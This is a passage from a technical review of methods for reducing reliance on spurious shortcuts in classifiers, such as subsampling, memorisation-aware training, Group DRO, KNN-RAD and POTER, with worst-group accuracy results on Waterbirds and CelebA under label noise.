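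The networks in these runs had therefore memorised little, as the first explanation requires. This would also explain why a penalty that limits memorisation brought no benefit. But with so little memorisation, the runs do not test the theory of interpolating models, and memorisation cannot explain most of the lost accuracy. Qiao and Low also stopped training early on these datasets but not on Colored MNIST, so pretraining may not be the main reason for the difference.

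Qiao and Low's second explanation is that the shortcut may be no easier to learn than the invariant feature. They suspect this of gender in CelebA but did not measure it. One could train the same network to predict each feature separately, using balanced data, and compare how quickly it learns them. The explanation is less convincing for Waterbirds, where networks trained to convergence misclassify most of the worst group.

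The third explanation is that the two environments are too similar for IRM and V-REx to detect the shortcut. Qiao and Low put the difference in correlation strength below two percentage points, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. The group counts give a somewhat larger difference for Waterbirds+, where γ is 96.6% in one environment and 93.4% in the other. On CelebA+ the environments are nearly identical. The proportion of men who are blond is 1.4% in one and 2.7% in the other, and the proportion of women is the same in both.

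Label noise makes the environments more alike when the labels are flipped after the backgrounds are assigned, because it multiplies the difference between environments in how often background and recorded label agree by 1 − 2η. In Colored MNIST the colours follow the recorded labels, so the difference stays at ten points whatever the noise rate.

Without label noise on Waterbirds+, the IRM penalty for a classifier that uses only the shortcut is 29% of the penalty for the colour-only classifier in Colored MNIST. It falls to 7% at η = 0.10 and 0.8% at η = 0.25, so it almost vanishes at the noise rates where IRM was supposed to help most. A larger penalty coefficient could compensate in principle, but it would also magnify chance differences between the environments, which have only 80 and 160 minority images.

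Whether label noise is added before or after the shortcut also changes what ERM should learn. At 25% noise, colour predicts the recorded label better than the digit does in Colored MNIST, but in Waterbirds the bird is still a better predictor than the background. Much of IRM's lead on Colored MNIST came from not relying on colour, which the noise had made more predictive than the digit. Adding noise to Waterbirds or CelebA does not make the shortcut more predictive than the intended feature.

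## Tests of remedies and what they show about the cause

Remedies can also test the mechanism. If large models keep the shortcut because the exceptions are easy to memorise, discarding majority examples should help where reweighting them does not. Signs of memorisation should also identify the minority examples. But networks memorise wrong labels too, so label noise should undermine any method that relies on these signs.

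### Discarding majority examples

Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest, then trained with the ordinary average loss. The smallest group in CelebA is the 1,387 blond men, so the four groups together keep 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. In Waterbirds, 224 images remain.

Reweighting leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, as shown earlier, but discarding examples removes constraints from the minimum-norm problem. In the earlier example with 10,000 correctly labelled examples and 500 exceptions, the minimum-norm solution misclassified 79% of the minority. If we cut the majority to 500, the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, so using it no longer reduces how much the model must memorise. The shortcut's weight falls to zero and the minority error falls to 16%, the lowest that the noisy invariant feature allows.

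The benchmark results match this prediction. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large model on the 3.4% subset and got a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with over 60% for large reweighted models and 25.6% for the best small reweighted model. On CelebA, Waterbirds and their simulated data, increasing model size reduced worst-group error with subsampling but raised it with reweighting.

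*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves that subsampling and reweighting would give the same classifier with unlimited data. The gap between them on CelebA must therefore come from the way large models fit a finite training set, which is direct evidence that reweighting fails because of memorisation. It is weaker evidence about plain ERM, because subsampling also removes the correlation from the training data, and that would help a model of any size. Subsampling also had a higher average error, at 11.1% compared with 4.6% for the largest ERM model.

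### Shifting the scores with held-out predictions

Memorisation-aware training (MAT), Bayat and colleagues' method, keeps all the data and changes the loss. It first trains two networks, each on a random half of the training set, and uses each to predict the labels of the other half. A network has not memorised these held-out images, so if it relies on the background, it gets the exceptions wrong even if it fits its own half perfectly.

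A calibration step converts each held-out prediction into p̄(y|x), an estimate of how likely each recorded label is given that prediction. MAT then trains a new model with scores f by minimising the average of

ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p̄(·|xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Suppose the held-out predictions follow the background exactly and γ = 0.95. The added term raises the score of the correct label by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 on a majority image and lowers it by 2.9 on an exception, so at the start of training the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on majority images and 0.05 on exceptions. Each example's influence on the weights is one minus this probability. The few exceptions therefore reduce the model's reliance on the background as strongly as the many majority images increase it, while both groups still increase its reliance on the invariant feature.

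The table compares MAT with ERM when both use group labels from the validation set to choose the model.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | MAT, worst group | ERM, average | MAT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Without any group labels, MAT still reaches 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA. On CivilComments its lead over ERM shrinks to 0.9 points.

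Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the model's confidence in each training example's label would fall if that example were left out of training. On Waterbirds, the estimated fall under ERM was larger for minority examples than for majority examples. Under MAT it was smaller overall and similar across the groups. MAT therefore reduced memorisation, but this does not establish that less memorisation caused the better accuracy, because a network that recognises the birds has fewer exceptions to memorise.

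The theory of perfect fits doesn't explain MAT's success, because adding a constant to a score is a form of reweighting, which has no effect in the limit of long training. In a small logistic regression, Bayat and colleagues show a shift that changes the final classifier, but they multiply that shift by ‖w‖, so it grows with the scores. MAT's shift is log p̄, which stays fixed. Their benchmark runs also stop early, at the best worst-group validation accuracy, so MAT's gains probably arise well before the limit.

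### Using memorisation to find the minority

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for signs of memorisation in the trained network. A prediction based on a rule that works for thousands of images should survive a change to the input better than one based on a fit to a single image. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training image and flagged the images whose predicted class changed.

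The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority is so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to the minority.

Kumar then divided each bird class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four sets. Based on the flagging rates, the background matched the bird in about 78% of the images drawn, down from 95%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when drawing equally from the true groups. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed.

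The predictions could also have changed without memorisation, because a strong blur removes the details of the bird but leaves the colours of the background. If the network had recognised a gull in a forest by its shape, the blur would leave it little but forest to classify. Blurring test images would help to separate the two explanations, since the network cannot have memorised those. If correctly classified minority images in the test set change class just as often, the method is detecting a conflict between bird and background.

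In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use memorisation to choose a small training set. They first train a biased network. After each pass, they give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, so that the network learns mainly the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores, much as in MAT.

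The method estimates memorisation from each image's average loss over training, which takes little compute. The loss under the biased network indicates how hard the background makes the image to classify, and the loss under the second network indicates how hard the bird is to classify. The method first selects images with a high loss under the biased network, which should mostly be exceptions. It then fills the remaining places from the other images, using their loss under the second network.

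Fazla and Hashemi then ran ordinary ERM, with the classes balanced, on the selected 10% of the data.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, all data | Worst-group accuracy, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% |

A random 10% of Waterbirds gave only 62.2%, so the gain comes from the selection, not from the smaller training set. A random 10% balanced with true group labels gave 92.7%, so the method nearly matches subsampling but doesn't need group labels.

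The gains of the two methods are not directly comparable, because ERM alone scores slightly higher here than Kumar's network did after rebalancing.

### Why wrong labels look like minority examples

Many methods treat a high loss or a wrong prediction as a sign that an example belongs to the minority. With 10% label noise, about 480 of the 4,795 training labels in Waterbirds are wrong, which is twice the number of minority images. The table gives the expected number of labels that disagree with the background, counted as in the section on label noise.

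| Noise rate η | Minority, correct label | Majority, wrong label | Share of disagreements that are correctly labelled minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 216 | 456 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 192 | 911 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 168 | 1,367 | 11% |

The other 24 wrong labels at η = 0.1 are in the minority groups, where they match the background.

Upweighting the disagreements therefore mostly increases the influence of wrong labels. Among majority images, the ratio of correct to wrong labels is (1 − η)/η, which is 9 at η = 0.1 and 2.3 at η = 0.3. If the extra weight exceeds this ratio, the wrong labels have more influence than the correct ones. Balancing the minority against the majority in Waterbirds takes a weight of about 19, which exceeds both ratios.

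Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassified and trains again. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with no added noise, 56.5% at 10% noise and 6.0% at 20%, according to figures Jo and colleagues quote from an earlier paper. An accuracy of 6.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, means the network predicts the wrong label for nearly every example in at least one group.

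Making the first network resistant to label noise does not solve the problem. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that such a network still disagrees with the wrong labels, so mislabelled examples still end up among its errors. Selecting the errors with the highest loss increases their share. In Waterbirds, a mislabelled majority image tends to have a higher loss than a correctly labelled minority image because neither its bird nor its background matches its label, whereas in the minority image only the background fails to match. In their tests on Waterbirds, SELF, a method that retrains the last layer on the highest-loss errors, fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% noise.

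The selection method of Fazla and Hashemi has the same weakness. It would choose about 480 images from Waterbirds, but at 10% label noise, the predictions of a network that follows the background differ from the labels on about 670 images. If the method picked all 480 at random from those 670, two thirds of the selected labels would be wrong.

MAT should be less vulnerable, because its calibration step uses the recorded labels and the shift shrinks as they become less reliable. If the held-out predictions follow the background, the shift falls from 2.9 to 1.8 at η = 0.1 and to 0.8 at η = 0.3. With unlimited data, the model's own score for the true class of a majority image would be

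log((1 − η)/η) − shift

which is 0.4 at η = 0.1 and 0.1 at η = 0.3. The prediction is still correct, but the score is so close to zero that chance variation in a finite training set could reverse it.

### Group labels also become unreliable

Group DRO identifies the minority from group labels instead of from errors, but these labels usually combine the background with the recorded class. At 10% noise, the group recorded as "waterbird on land" contains about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds. If training gives the four recorded groups equal weight, 47% of the weight on landbirds on land goes to examples labelled "waterbird", although only 10% of these landbirds are mislabelled. At 30% noise the figure is 49%, which leaves almost no usable signal for the largest group in the dataset.

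Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, which is likely to be one full of wrong labels. This would explain why Group DRO loses its advantage even though it has group labels for the whole training set.

Errors in the background labels have a similar effect. When γ = 0.95 and 5% of the background labels are wrong, half the examples recorded as minority belong to the majority. Under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the groups, Stromberg and colleagues prove that the worst-group accuracy of both subsampling and reweighting falls towards that of ERM as this error rate approaches 50%.

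### How the methods compare under uniform noise

Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at the same rate in every group and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer of an ERM network with more weight on examples that the network predicts poorly. END selects examples by prediction uncertainty, regardless of whether the predictions match the labels. The figures for END come from the paper that introduced it.

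| Method | No added noise | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

As label noise rises, the accuracy of AFR, which relies on the loss, and Group DRO, which relies on group losses, falls close to chance. END is less accurate than both without added noise, but its accuracy barely changes as noise rises. This fits the counts above. A network that has learned something about both features should be confident about a mislabelled majority image, because bird and background agree, and less certain about a minority image, where they conflict. Uncertainty can therefore distinguish the two kinds of image when the loss cannot.

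On CelebA at 30% noise, POTER reaches 78.2% and END 77.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. KNN-RAD scores 70.2%, AFR 58.8% and Group DRO 54.8%. On CivilComments, where the main imbalance is between the classes, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR all score about 63% at 30% noise. AFR already balances the classes, and under noise its validation step tends to select nearly equal weights within each class.

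### Correcting labels by a vote of neighbours

KNN-RAD is designed to correct wrong labels before it identifies minority examples. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The method replaces each image's label with the majority label among the k images with the nearest embeddings. It then trains a linear classifier with a strong L1 penalty, so that the classifier learns mainly the shortcut, and treats the images it misclassifies as minority examples. Finally, it retrains the last layer with extra weight on those examples.

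If all 21 nearest neighbours have the same true class and 30% of labels are wrong, the vote is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if the embeddings group images by background rather than by bird, the neighbours of a waterbird on land will mostly be landbirds, and the vote will replace its correct label with a wrong one.

This may explain much of the disagreement between two published results. Stromberg and colleagues report 86.9% for KNN-RAD on Waterbirds at 30% noise, 18 points more than Jo and colleagues found. Stromberg and colleagues used embeddings from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data for retraining the last layer. Those data were half of the validation set, in which the background does not predict the bird. Jo and colleagues added noise to the full training pipeline.

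### Weighting by optimal transport

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, computes its weights by comparing the training images with a reference set of validation images whose class and background are known. It does not use the model's errors. A network pretrained on ImageNet provides the embeddings, so noisy training labels cannot affect them.

Within each recorded class, POTER solves an optimal transport problem. One can picture the training images as heaps of earth and the reference images as holes. The task is to find the cheapest way to move all the earth into the holes, where moving a unit costs the squared distance between the two embeddings. The solution gives every training image i a potential fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that heap were slightly larger. The image's weight in training is then

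wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Images in regions that the training set overrepresents relative to the reference have high potentials and get low weights.

Without added noise, the average weight on Waterbirds, relative to 1 under ERM, is 0.31 for landbirds on land, 1.87 for waterbirds on water, 6.32 for landbirds on water and 10.19 for waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues also tried weights based only on the distance to nearby reference images, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Plain distances let any number of training images get a high weight from the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport limits how much weight each reference image can contribute.

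Jo and colleagues explain POTER's resistance to label noise with the example of an image of a landbird on land, mislabelled as a waterbird. POTER compares the image with those of real waterbirds and gives it a low weight because its embedding is far from theirs. This explanation requires embeddings that separate the two kinds of bird even when the backgrounds match. But Jo and colleagues solve the transport problem separately for each class because different birds on the same background can have similar embeddings. Measuring the average weight of the mislabelled images at each noise rate would test this explanation.

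POTER's weights set how often each image is drawn. This is a form of reweighting, so the weights would not matter in the maximum-margin limit. On Waterbirds, however, Jo and colleagues used a strong penalty on the model's parameters and kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy, so training probably stayed far from that limit. Images with weights near zero are also hardly ever drawn, which has almost the same effect as discarding them. POTER's success therefore supports the claim that the weighting signal matters under noise, but it does not test the theory about models that fit their training data perfectly.

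### Noise concentrated in the minority

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Noise rate in the minority | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |

At 60% label noise, about 144 of the 240 minority labels are wrong. These are only 3% of the training set, yet KNN-RAD misclassifies nearly all of its worst group. Even when an image's neighbours are all minority images of the same bird type, most of them are mislabelled, so the vote tends to confirm the wrong label.

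With more than half of the minority labels wrong, a model that follows the background also has fewer labels to memorise than one that follows the bird (here 96 instead of 144), as shown earlier. The background now matches 98% of the recorded labels and the bird 97%, so ERM would favour the background even with unlimited data of this kind. The training labels alone don't indicate that the bird is the intended feature, so a successful method needs other information.

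On CelebA, with noise only among the blond men, KNN-RAD falls from 79.4% to 63.7% and POTER from 90.6% to 84.8% over the same range.

### What POTER needs in return

POTER gets the missing information from a clean validation set with group labels. On Waterbirds, the reference for the concentrated-noise tests is 599 minority images, including 133 of waterbirds on land, compared with only 56 such images in the training set. Jo and colleagues also use the validation groups to tune the method and choose the final model.

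They tested how far these requirements can be relaxed on Waterbirds, without added noise in the training labels:

- With about 60 reference images instead of 599, worst-group accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 90.9% for the full reference.
- With 30% of the reference labels flipped, it was 82.5%. Because landbirds are more common, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were then landbirds.
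- With no group labels at all, using the whole validation set as the reference and average accuracy to choose the model, it was 89.3%.

The last result depends on the Waterbirds validation set, which divides each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If the validation set had the same correlation as the training data, nothing would lead POTER to favour the exceptions. Jo and colleagues also leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation set.

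Some of POTER's advantage may come from the clean images rather than from optimal transport. Retraining only the last layer on the same 599 images, with their correct labels, would be a useful comparison at each noise rate.
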